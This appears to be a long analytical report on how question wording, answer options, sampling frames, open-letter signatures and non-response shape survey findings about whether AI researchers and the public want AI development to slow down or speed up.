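| More AI researchers want to speed up than slow down | Both "faster" answers | 38.4% |
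| Most AI researchers don't want AI to go faster | "Slower" and "current speed" | 61.6% |
| Nearly two-thirds of AI researchers don't want AI to slow down | "Faster" and "current speed" | 65.3% |
| Most AI researchers who want a change want more speed | "Faster", out of everyone who took a side | 52.5% |
| Eight in ten AI researchers want roughly today's speed | "Current speed" and both "somewhat" answers | 79.6% |

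All six headlines describe the respondents accurately. Campaigners on either side can report a larger share by adding the 27% who chose "current speed", which raises the figure from 35% to 62% for a slowdown campaign and from 38% to 65% for an acceleration campaign.

The median answer is harder to manipulate. If the 646 answers are ordered from slowest to fastest, the middle two are both "current speed". At least 100 of the 174 people who gave that answer would have to switch to "slower" before the median moved. But the median doesn't show which side has more supporters, which is usually what people want to know.

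### When the middle answer disappears

Schuman and Presser tested the effect of offering a middle option in several split-ballot experiments for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one, interviewers asked Americans whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain. About 22% volunteered that it should stay as it was when the question didn't offer that option, and about 40% chose it when the question did. In most of their experiments, offering the middle option raised the share of people choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points. Graham Kalton and colleagues found increases of 15 to 49 points in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (1980).

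In the ESPAI, 26.9% of respondents chose "current speed". If 10 to 20 of those percentage points came from people who chose it only because it was on the list, then without it about 39% to 44% of respondents would have chosen "slower" and 44% to 49% "faster". If everyone had taken a side, the figures would have been 47.5% and 52.5%, so support for slowing could rise by 13 points with no change of opinion.

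These figures assume that the people in the middle would split the same way as everyone else. The divorce experiment supports this assumption, since about 39% of the people who took a side wanted easier divorce when the middle option was missing and 41% did when it was offered. But in *Experiments with the Middle Response Alternative in Survey Questions* (1987), George Bishop found that people who choose a middle option don't necessarily divide like other respondents when they have to take a side.

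American polls about AI also give some reason for doubt. Three of the polls below offered a middle answer, and two reported only two answers.

| Poll of Americans | Cautious answer | Middle answer | Fast answer | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast 64% | About right 27% | Too slow 8% | – |
| Pew, February 2026 | Too quickly 63% | About the right pace 19% | Too slowly 2% | 16% |
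| Fox News, published February 2026 | Too quickly, about 60% | About the right pace, about 33% | – | – |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, about 80% | – | Rapid development, about 20% | – |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Slowly 77% | – | Quickly 23% | – |

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of people said AI was developing too fast, eight times as many as said too slowly. If the middle group had only two answers and split in the same proportions, 89% of Americans would choose caution. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), which offered two answers, 77% did. Only about half of the middle group would have to choose caution to raise the figure from 64% to 77%. The two Fox News polls, described in *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) and *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025), imply that about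 six in ten would.

This is weak evidence, because the questions differed in other ways. The two-answer polls mentioned reasons for speed, such as quicker breakthroughs or staying ahead of China, which could have attracted people who otherwise preferred caution. Still, people in the middle would plausibly split more evenly than people with firm opinions.

Splitting the ESPAI's middle group evenly instead of in proportion would raise the share for "slower" only from 47.5% to 48.2%. The result would change only if the middle group leaned clearly to one side. For example, "slower" would have a majority if 100 of the 174 respondents in that group leaned towards it.

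Nobody has reported which way respondents who choose "current speed" lean. A study by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, suggests that few of them are indifferent. Among 2,352 AI scientists, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 0.2% were indifferent. People who choose "current speed" because they are torn may be easy to sway either way.

Nearly all ESPAI respondents gave probabilities for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so anyone could use the published data to check whether the people who chose "current speed" gave probabilities more like those of the "slower" group or the "faster" group. A future survey could do better by keeping the middle option and asking those who choose it which way they lean: "If the speed had to change, would you rather it went up or down?"

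### People who don't know

Some people choose the middle option because they have no opinion. Offering a "don't know" option separates them from people who prefer the current pace, but it can also reduce the number who choose the other answers.

Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether they agreed that Russian leaders were trying to get along with America. About 15% said they had no opinion. When interviewers mentioned in advance that people might not have an opinion, about 38% said they had none. Agreement fell from 50% to 39% and disagreement from 35% to 23%. The gap between the two sides changed little, but it would no longer have been accurate to report that half of Americans agreed.

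"Don't know" answers can also create a gap between researchers and the public. In the UCL survey, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers thought AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work, compared with 37% of the public in a UK poll. O'Donovan and colleagues attribute part of this gap to "don't know" answers, which 25% of the public gave, compared with 5% of researchers. Among people with an opinion, support was about 49% for both the public and academics, and about 45% for industry researchers.

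Because so few researchers chose "don't know" on the question about training data, leaving that option out of a pace question probably matters less for them than for the public. But more researchers might be unsure about the best speed for AI worldwide than about training data, which many of them work with.

The AP-NORC and Pew Research Center polls hint at how unsure people answer when they can't say they are unsure. Almost the same share in both polls said AI was moving too fast, but fewer people said the pace was about right or too slow in Pew's poll, which had a "not sure" option. This would happen if unsure people mostly avoid "too fast" when they have to choose. Opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the polls, so only a split-ballot experiment could confirm this explanation.

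### The order and balance of the answers

People tend to favour answers near the top of a written list, perhaps because they stop reading once they find one that seems good enough. In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin describe an experiment in which Americans read a list of 13 qualities and chose the three most desirable in a child. They chose a quality more often when it came early in the list. When an interviewer reads the answers aloud, people often favour the last ones, because they remember those best.

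Grace and colleagues list the ESPAI speed options from "much slower" to "much faster". If respondents saw them in that order too, any tendency to choose earlier options would have raised support for slowing. The effect is probably small, since people can easily predict the rest of a list that runs from slow to fast. Reversing the list for a random half of respondents would measure the effect.

In its June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) varied whether people first saw "more excited than concerned" or "more concerned than excited". This evens out any advantage either option gets from being listed first. But "equally concerned and excited" always came last, so its position could still have affected the share who chose it, which was 37%.

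The number of options on each side also matters. In *Response Scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how long they watched television each day. One group's options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours". The other group's started at "up to 2½ hours" and went much higher. In the first group, 16% reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with 38% in the second. People seem to assume that the middle of a list describes a typical person.

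The ESPAI list had two answers on each side of "current speed". If a pollster instead offered "stop", "much slower", "somewhat slower", "current speed" and "faster", "somewhat slower" would be in the middle, and more people might treat it as the normal answer. A list with three degrees of "faster" and only one of "slower" could shift answers toward "faster" in the same way.

### "Stop" beside "slow"

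In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A poll can produce this result only if it lets people distinguish between slowing and stopping. The November 2026 survey of researchers, as Sandle reported it, combined the two, so its "more than half" can't show whether researchers also wanted to slow development but not stop it.

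Adding "stop" also gives people who want a halt their own answer, which should reduce the number who choose "slow" or "much slower". But it can increase support for "slow" by making it look like a compromise. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky found this effect with cameras in *Choice in Context* (1992). People choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one split evenly. When the researchers added an expensive camera, 57% chose the mid-priced one and 22% the cheap one.

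If people choose a pace for AI the way shoppers choose cameras, some who would pick "current speed" over "slow" might pick "slow" once "stop" is also an option. Adding "as fast as possible" could similarly lead more people to pick "somewhat faster". The effect could be much smaller among researchers, who may have firmer views about AI than shoppers have about cameras.

Few researchers seem to have wanted AI progress to stop in 2023. In the ESPAI, 60 of the 675 respondents chose "much slower" or "other", so at most about 9% wanted a stop, unless some who did chose a milder answer. Many of the 60 probably did not want a stop either.

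Support for stopping also depends on what would stop and for how long. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Americans divided on whether AI will make things better or worse* (2024), 22% of Americans supported a ban on new AI research and 35% opposed it. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. A pause with a safety condition sounds more temporary than a ban on research, which might be permanent.

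### Agreeing with a statement

The UCL team asked researchers how much they agreed with a statement about developing AI "as quickly as possible". Agree–disagree questions are quick to write and answer, but some people agree out of habit or politeness, and disagreement can mean several things.

Schuman and Presser demonstrated the first problem with a question about crime. About 60% of Americans in one random group agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. In another, about 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. These shares add up to about 117%, but they would total at most 100% if everyone answered consistently, so about 17% of people seem to have agreed with whichever statement they received.

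Acquiescence would therefore have raised the 29% who supported maximum speed in the UCL survey. If a share *a* of respondents agree with any statement, and a share *t* of the others really support this one, then

observed agreement = a + (1 − a) × t

If *a* is 17%, as in the crime experiment, real support would be about 14%. That is close to the 15.6% who chose "much faster" in the ESPAI, so acquiescence could in principle explain the whole difference between the two surveys. It probably doesn't, because acquiescence is generally weaker among people with more education, and 71% of the UCL respondents had PhDs. If *a* is 5%, real support would be 25% and real opposition about 42% instead of 40%.

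If the UCL team had used the statement "AI development should slow down", acquiescence would have inflated support for slowing instead. Giving each statement to half the respondents would show how large this effect is among AI researchers.

Acquiescence can also make two opinions look connected. The UCL respondents who agreed that AGI was inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If the two opinions were unrelated but 5% of respondents agreed with both statements out of habit, about 33% of those who agreed that AGI was inevitable would support maximum speed, compared with 25% of everyone else. But at least some of the differences between the two groups are real, because they also answered the open question about worries differently, and that question had no statement to agree with. Only 2% of those who agreed that AGI was inevitable named hype as a worry, compared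 with 10% of those who didn't.

Disagreement is difficult to interpret because people who want very different speeds, including the present one, can all reject "as quickly as possible". To see how much this matters, imagine giving the UCL statement to the 2023 ESPAI respondents. There are at least two sensible ways they could answer:

| Preferred pace in the ESPAI | Loose reading: "AI should go faster" | Stricter reading: "AI should go at nearly full speed" |
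|---|---|---|
| Much faster (15.6%) | Agree | Agree |
| Somewhat faster (22.8%) | Agree | Neither |
| Current speed (26.9%) | Neither | Disagree |
| Slower (34.7%) | Disagree | Disagree |
| **Total who disagree** | **34.7%** | **61.6%** |

The UCL figure of about 40% lies between these two totals, so it is compatible with the ESPAI result, even though the UCL survey might seem to show more opposition to speed.

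Willem Saris and colleagues compared agree–disagree statements with questions whose answers describe the opinion directly, such as "slower" or "faster". *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010) reports experiments in the European Social Survey in which people answered questions on the same topics in both forms. The direct questions generally gave better measurements, meaning that more of the variation in the answers came from people's opinions and less from error or habits such as acquiescence. By this standard, the ESPAI format measures preferred pace better than the UCL format, but the UCL statement measures how many people say they support maximum speed, which the ESPAI can't.

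Agree–disagree statements can also leave a threshold undefined. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which 36% agreed that it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 3% could reasonably agree or disagree, depending on what they think "plausible" means.

### One worry or eleven

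When the UCL team asked researchers for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3.4% of replies mentioned existential risk. In the ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Karanam, who coded most of the UCL replies, called them a corrective to media hype about existential risk, while the ESPAI seems to show that many researchers take such risks seriously. Both can be right, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something else.

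The questions measure different things. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 95% chance of flooding elections with false information could easily name false information if asked for one worry. In the ESPAI, the same person could answer 5% and would count among the 58%.

The 1,345 people who rated the ESPAI's 11 troubling scenarios could also express strong concern about all of them. More than 30% considered each scenario a "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the share was highest for the spread of false information, at 86%. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. So in both surveys, researchers were more often worried about misinformation than about an AI catastrophe.

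People also tend to choose a listed option, even when they can give their own answer. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked one group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Only about 2% named any of four preselected problems, which included pollution and the quality of public schools. When another group saw those four on a list and could still name something else, about 60% chose one of the four. The ESPAI respondents could add a scenario of their own, but only 115 of the 1,345 did.

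A list can therefore exaggerate how often people think about a subject. An open question can understate how many people care about it, because they leave out worries that seem obvious, don't come to mind quickly or take effort to explain. About 13% of the UCL respondents left the question blank.

With an open question, researchers choose the categories after people have answered. The UCL team had separate categories for existential risk (3.4%) and for alignment and control (4.0%), which covers fears that AI won't follow human values or instructions. Existential risk ranked 16th on its own, but combined with alignment and control it could reach 7.4% and rank fourth, just above the effect on jobs. The combined share would be lower if some replies mentioned both. Other categories could also merge, and "malicious use" and "misuse" would still be far ahead. Karanam acknowledges that subjective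 judgment shaped the categories, and notes that more people worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI than about existential risk.

The low figure for existential risk is good evidence that few AI researchers considered it their greatest worry in 2024, but only weak evidence that the rest dismissed it. A survey could measure what worries researchers most and how much each risk concerns them by asking the open question first, so that no list influences the answers, and then asking everyone to rate the same set of risks.

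### More safety research, at no stated cost

In the 2023 ESPAI, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, twice the share who preferred slower AI progress. Both questions had a middle option for the present situation and answers on either side of it, so a missing middle option can't explain the difference.

Part of the explanation may be that slower AI progress has an obvious drawback, since any benefits arrive later, while the safety question didn't mention what society would have to give up. Respondents could imagine extra money for safety research without taking it from medicine, education or their own field. Similarly, fewer people say that a city should have better parks when the question mentions a tax increase.

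Another set of ESPAI questions came closer to presenting a trade-off. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI could follow a request to the letter and still produce something nobody wanted. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But when Grace and colleagues asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, respondents did not generally consider it more valuable. Support looked weaker when respondents had to make that comparison, though Russell's problem is only one part of safety research, and a researcher could think it important but too early to solve.

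The share who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, and this trend is more convincing than the level in any one year. None of these surveys mentioned a trade-off, so that omission can't explain the increase. Safety research also probably received more attention in 2023 than in 2016, so if researchers had wanted the same total amount throughout, fewer should have asked for more.

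A surveyor could test how much of the 70% depends on extra safety research seeming free by asking half of the respondents the original question and telling the other half, before they answer, that the money would come from research on making AI more capable. A fair comparison with pace would also require versions of the pace question that included a downside of going slower and a downside of going faster.

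## Who is asked: which people count as experts

A survey's wording affects only the people who receive it. In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues, so an economist who studied automation but hadn't published in any of them could not take part, however much she knew about AI.

The sampling frame excludes people like her before the surveyor sends any invitations. Non-response comes later, when some of the people invited don't reply. Payment and reminders can reduce non-response, but they can't bring in people the frame left out. Even if all 18,459 people whom AI Impacts reached had answered, eliminating non-response bias, the survey would still have missed the economist's opinion.

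A survey meant to describe authors at leading AI conferences doesn't need to include economists. Their absence becomes a problem when a newspaper reports the result as the opinion of "experts", because readers may picture a wider group of people, or people with a different kind of knowledge.

### What an expert on pace would know

An "expert on the pace of AI" could be someone who understands the technology, forecasts well, knows how AI affects society, or knows which policies would change the pace of AI development. Few people are strong in all four areas.

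| Person | Technology | Forecasting | Social effects | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference author | Strong in their own specialty | No special training | Usually outside their research | Usually outside their research |
| Laboratory employee | Strong, and may include unreleased models | No special training, but sees new results early | Usually outside their work | May know how a rule would affect their company |
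| Economist who studies automation | Often limited | Some practice, mostly with economic data | Strong on jobs and growth | Strong on costs and incentives |
| AI ethicist | Varies widely | No special training | Strong on bias, privacy and who bears the harm | Often strong on accountability |

Surveyors who want technical knowledge would invite conference authors and laboratory employees, but to learn what a slowdown would do to wages, they should start with economists. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own survey, describing their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect AI's progress.

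The choice of whom to ask can change the answer a great deal. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally. The three groups of experts were small enough that chance could explain the differences between them. But the 95% range for the superforecasters (0.10% to 0.75%) lies well below the range for the existential risk specialists (1.9% to 14%), so an organiser could have multiplied the estimate by about 12 by asking those specialists instead of the superforecasters.

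Technical skill doesn't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying switched on. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may seek them out.

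Someone strong in all four subjects would still have to decide what matters most. Two experts could agree on every forecast and still disagree about pace, because one gives more weight to patients waiting for new treatments and the other to a small chance of disaster. Later events can't settle that disagreement the way they can settle a dispute between forecasters. Choosing whom to ask about the best pace for AI therefore partly means choosing whose priorities should count.

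### The lists in use

None of the main surveys covers all four kinds of expert equally.

| Survey | People on the list | Mostly missing | Evidence about its lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | Everyone who published at one of six AI venues in 2022 | Ethicists, economists and company staff who don't publish | Authors from the two original venues and the four added ones gave similar forecasts |
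| UCL survey, 2024 | Authors of AI papers posted on arXiv from 2020 to early 2024 | Company staff who don't publish | 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations |
| AAAI survey | Members of an AI society, of whom 475 replied | People in other fields | 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI |
| Pew's AI experts, 2024 | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States; 1,013 replied | Researchers in other countries | More optimistic about AI than the public, but also wanted more regulation |
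| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | People attending a summit on existential risk, 59 of whom let the organisers publish their answers | People who consider such risks remote | Median chance of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |

ESPAI's six venues are three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two broader AI conferences (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). An author needs only one paper to be on the list, so a doctoral student counts as much as the head of a laboratory. These authors' careers depend on AI progress, which might lead them to prefer a faster pace, but Grace and colleagues have no matching group of outsiders to compare them with.

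The UCL list is wider, because arXiv accepts papers that no conference has reviewed. O'Donovan and colleagues took authors from four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. An ethicist or economist could qualify by posting a paper in one of them. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, while nearly 5% said "slightly" and 32 people said "not at all". The team offered the survey only in English, so it may have missed some people who write papers in English but prefer to answer surveys in another language.

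It is hard to guess whether respondents to the AAAI survey would lean toward a faster or slower pace. A member who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI may see little danger in going faster, but also little reason to hurry.

The safety leaders lean much more clearly toward concern about existential risk. Their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 25%, compared with 5% in most versions of the ESPAI question, and most expected even odds of AGI by 2035. The two surveys differ in other ways, since the safety leaders answered more than two years later and their question covered causes besides AI. But people who attend a summit on existential risk have usually concluded beforehand that the risk is serious. Many of them would presumably like AI to advance more slowly, although they were asked how to spend money on reducing risks, not how fast AI should advance.

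Even when a group leans strongly one way, that doesn't predict every answer. The safety leaders were worried about AI and favoured spending more on the danger of people using it to seize power, but they leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems taking over by themselves.

Other surveys ask policy specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes its survey of national security leaders, which asked them to weigh the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI against the goal of keeping the United States ahead. For 61% of them, the chance had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. Security officials think about this trade-off professionally and most conference authors don't, so asking both groups the same question would show how much that experience matters.

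*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) comes closer to showing how the choice of respondents affects a result, because it reports one questionnaire given to two kinds of audience. In the summer of 2018, the researchers approached random attendees at two large AI conferences in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. They received 119 complete answers from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. The Prague attendees expected human-level AI sooner. With equal numbers from each city, the overall forecast would have been earlier.

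Using the same list doesn't guarantee the same answers, though. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, the two conferences that AI Impacts used for its early surveys. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI was 2%, compared with 5% in the ESPAI surveys of 2016 and 2022. The surveys differed in their years and authors, but the contrast suggests that lists may not explain every gap between two surveys.

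### The dispute over the ethics venues

AI Impacts tripled its number of venues in 2023, partly to answer complaints that its earlier surveys represented the field poorly. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the list was still too narrow. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said it left out FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. She called these the top venues for AI and ethics.

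In its FAQ, AI Impacts defends using fixed lists of venues as more transparent than judging who is an expert or letting a survey spread from person to person. It chose NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR because researchers widely regard them as the top machine learning conferences. The FAQ doesn't mention the ethics conferences.

This transparency is a good answer to anyone who suspects the organisers of hand-picking people who agree with them. It doesn't answer Mitchell's objection, because a list of eight venues would be just as transparent as a list of six, but it did make her objection possible, since anyone can read the list and see who is missing. By the same standard, AI Impacts is a little harsh on the UCL survey when it says that O'Donovan and colleagues chose the population and did not make it transparent. They name their arXiv categories and dates, and both teams had to choose a population.

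The underlying disagreement is about whom the survey should represent. If it should represent people who build and study machine learning systems, most ethicists would be excluded. But ESPAI also asked about inequality, misinformation and how fast AI should go, and an ethicist may know more about those subjects than a specialist in computer vision.

How much could the omission matter? Suppose that the ethics venues would have added 1,000 authors to the 21,800 on the list, that everyone replied at the same rate, and that 70% of the new people wanted slower progress and 15% faster. These numbers are invented and the 70% is deliberately high. The results would be:

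slower = (21,800 × 34.7% + 1,000 × 70%) / 22,800 = 36.2%

faster = (21,800 × 38.4% + 1,000 × 15%) / 22,800 = 37.4%

Support for slowing would rise by only 1.5 points, because the ethicists would make up less than 5% of the list. But the lead for faster progress would shrink from 3.7 points to 1.1. A journalist could ignore the missing venues when reporting that about a third of researchers wanted AI to slow down, but not when reporting that more wanted it to speed up than slow down.

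Ethicists might also answer differently. Some may care much more about who controls AI than about how fast it advances, and could choose "current speed" or "other".

### How much groups of researchers differ

The choice of whom to survey affects the results only if the people left out would answer differently, and among technical researchers the measured differences are often small. Grace and colleagues compared authors from NeurIPS and ICML with authors from the four venues added in 2023, and the two groups' forecasts for when machines will outperform people at every task differed by about three months. Asking for probabilities instead of years shifted the same forecast by 17 years. Comparing these venues reveals little about how ethicists would answer, however, because the added venues publish much the same kind of work as the original two.

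The type of employer made little difference in the ESPAI either. Researchers in industry and in universities gave extremely bad outcomes the same median probability, 5%. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75% for extremely good outcomes compared with 10% for university researchers. In the UCL survey, people in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more of them named hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%).

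A much wider gap appeared in interviews that included people at the companies building the most capable models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, defined in the paper as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

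Most of the frontier researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI systems that do AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome, and they were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth. Everyone at the frontier companies reported regular discussions of automated AI research at work, while one doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

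The participants offered several explanations for this gap, each with different implications for which group to trust. Some laboratory staff said they had watched earlier objections to rapid progress fail one after another. If that explains the gap, laboratory staff have better information and their answers should carry more weight. But participants also said that firm believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the laboratories, in which case the difference existed before anyone saw an unreleased model. Sceptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. Academics have incentives too, since peer review rewards criticism.

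The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whom O'Donovan and colleagues cite, argued that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. The interviews seem to show the reverse, with the people closest to frontier models the most confident about where AI was heading. Their confidence was about technical progress, though, and they could be very unsure about its consequences.

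These interviews can't be used to estimate percentages for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so they mostly reached people who had already thought about the subject. A single researcher developed the themes, and an AI model sorted participants into the categories that show the split. The interviewers also didn't ask about preferred pace, and someone who expects explosive progress might want to slow it down or be eager for it to begin. Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, which means many of the academics were worried despite their doubts about speed.

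The two large surveys and the interviews don't contradict each other, because "industry" in the ESPAI includes any company whose staff publish at the six venues. A researcher in this group who improves delivery routes for a retailer may have more in common with a professor than with someone training a frontier model.

Where people studied made more difference than where they worked. ESPAI respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. But a professor from China interviewed by Field and colleagues reported that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. The ESPAI result comes from several hundred researchers and is better evidence of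 what researchers think, although many of them may have left Asia after their first degree.

People who had thought more about advanced AI also gave somewhat higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 9% against 5% for those who had thought little about it. The gap looks much larger in a table from Grace and colleagues, where 71% of people who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Together, those percentages represent about 1,000 people. But only about 1,030 respondents in the whole survey gave 10% or more, which would leave almost nobody among the roughly 970 who had thought a moderate amount. The table probably contains an error, so the medians are safer to use.

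The only published split among researchers on pace comes from the UCL survey, where people who considered AGI inevitable were more in favor of speed. That result doesn't hold for every group of experts. The safety leaders also expected AGI, most of them within ten years, but they were among the most worried people anyone has surveyed.

### What the mix does to the result

Suppose that 30% of academics and 50% of laboratory staff want slower progress. These shares are invented, since neither the ESPAI nor the UCL paper reports preferred pace by employer. If *w* is the share of respondents who work in laboratories, the survey will report

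share wanting slower progress = (1 − w) × 30% + w × 50%

A sample of 80% academics and 20% laboratory staff gives 34% support for slowing AI, while an equal mix gives 40%. If one pollster used the first mix in spring and another used the second in autumn, newspapers could report a six-point rise in support even though nobody had changed their mind.

Changing the mix of groups moves the result by the gap between the groups multiplied by the change in the mix, here 20 points × 0.3, or 6 points. If the groups were only five points apart, the same change would move the result by 1.5 points. So a different mix matters little when the groups hold similar opinions, as industry and academic researchers seem to on extinction. A list of frontier laboratory staff or safety leaders could change the result much more.

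In this example, changing the mix of respondents can only move the overall figure between 30% and 50%, because that figure is an average of the two groups. The same limit applies to the apparent rise from 35% in the 2023 ESPAI to the "more than half" of researchers who favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI in November 2026. A different mix could explain the whole rise only if the new survey drew heavily on groups in which a majority already wanted to slow down in 2023. Ordinary differences between universities and companies probably wouldn't be enough.

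Whether 34% or 40% is the correct figure depends on whom it is meant to describe. If four in five AI researchers are academics, 34% describes AI researchers as a whole. A government that wants to know what the builders of frontier models think should look at the 50% figure. The simplest remedy is to publish each group's answers separately, so that readers can weight them to suit their question.

### Counting signatures

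An open letter is the extreme case of selection, because it has no invitation list, people decide for themselves whether to sign, and signing can only express agreement.

Employees of AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. Stan reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and the statement's own page later listed 1,171 and then 1,386. The count rose by 22% because more people signed, which is not evidence that opinion inside the companies had shifted.

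We can't calculate what share of eligible employees signed, because the statement doesn't include the number of people who could have signed. The signers would be 28% of the eligible employees if the companies had 5,000 of them, but less than 3% if they had 50,000. Even deciding who is eligible is difficult, because Google and Meta employ many people whose work has nothing to do with frontier AI.

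Knowing the number of eligible employees still wouldn't give the share who agree. If *N* people could sign, a share *s* of them agree with the statement, and a share *r* of those who agree actually sign, then

signatures = N × s × r

With 10,000 eligible employees, 1,386 signatures could mean that 20% agreed and about 69% of those signed, or that 90% agreed and about 15% of those signed. Some who agreed may never have seen the statement, or may not have wanted their employer to see their name on it. Employees who wanted AI to speed up could only leave their names off the list, so readers can't distinguish them from employees who were on holiday.

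The signatures are good evidence for a more modest claim, that at least some senior people building AI want the ability to slow it down. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and the chief executive of Anthropic. This claim holds even if we don't know what share of AI developers agree with them.

*Pacing the Frontier*, which they signed, was also milder than much of the coverage suggested. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate change of pace would require. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, and it names no speed, date or limit. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) nevertheless reported that the staff had urged the government to slow the pace of AI development.

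Some signatories wanted a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed for a more cautious reason, to make it widely known that coordination might be needed. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse. As with the 2023 pause letter, people with different opinions signed the same statement.

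White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Dario Amodei went further in his September essay than the statement he had signed, urging companies to slow down. It would be a mistake to count all 1,386 signatories as supporters of that essay, because many of them may want a way to slow AI development without wanting anyone to use it yet.

A survey could measure opinion on the statement's request among technical staff at the same companies. The surveyor would show the request to a random sample of them, let them oppose it as easily as support it, and keep their names secret. To draw the sample, she would need staff lists, which only the companies have.

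## Who answers: non-response and how far it can move the result

A surveyor with a complete list of AI researchers would still have to persuade them to reply. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts reached 18,459 people, and 15,681 of them never answered a question. Survey researchers call this unit non-response, as distinct from item non-response, when someone takes part but skips a question.

A survey can have a low response rate even if the people who take part answer most of the questions. US government agencies must check a survey for bias if they expect fewer than 80% of people to take part, or fewer than 70% to answer a particular question, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013). These rules don't apply to the ESPAI, but its response rate of 15% is far below the first threshold. On average, 96% of the respondents who saw a question answered it, well above the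 second.

Most respondents didn't answer the question about preferred pace, mainly because AI Impacts asked only a random subset of them. This makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

### How far non-respondents could move the result

The error from non-response depends on how many people don't reply and how much their opinions differ from those of the people who do:

bias = share who don't reply × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

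Suppose 85% of the people invited don't reply. If 35% of respondents and 25% of non-respondents want slower progress, the survey overstates support for slowing by 85% of that 10-point gap, or 8.5 points.

In the ESPAI, 34.7% of respondents preferred slower progress. If x is the unknown share among non-respondents, then the share among everyone AI Impacts reached is

true share = 0.15 × 34.7% + 0.85 × x

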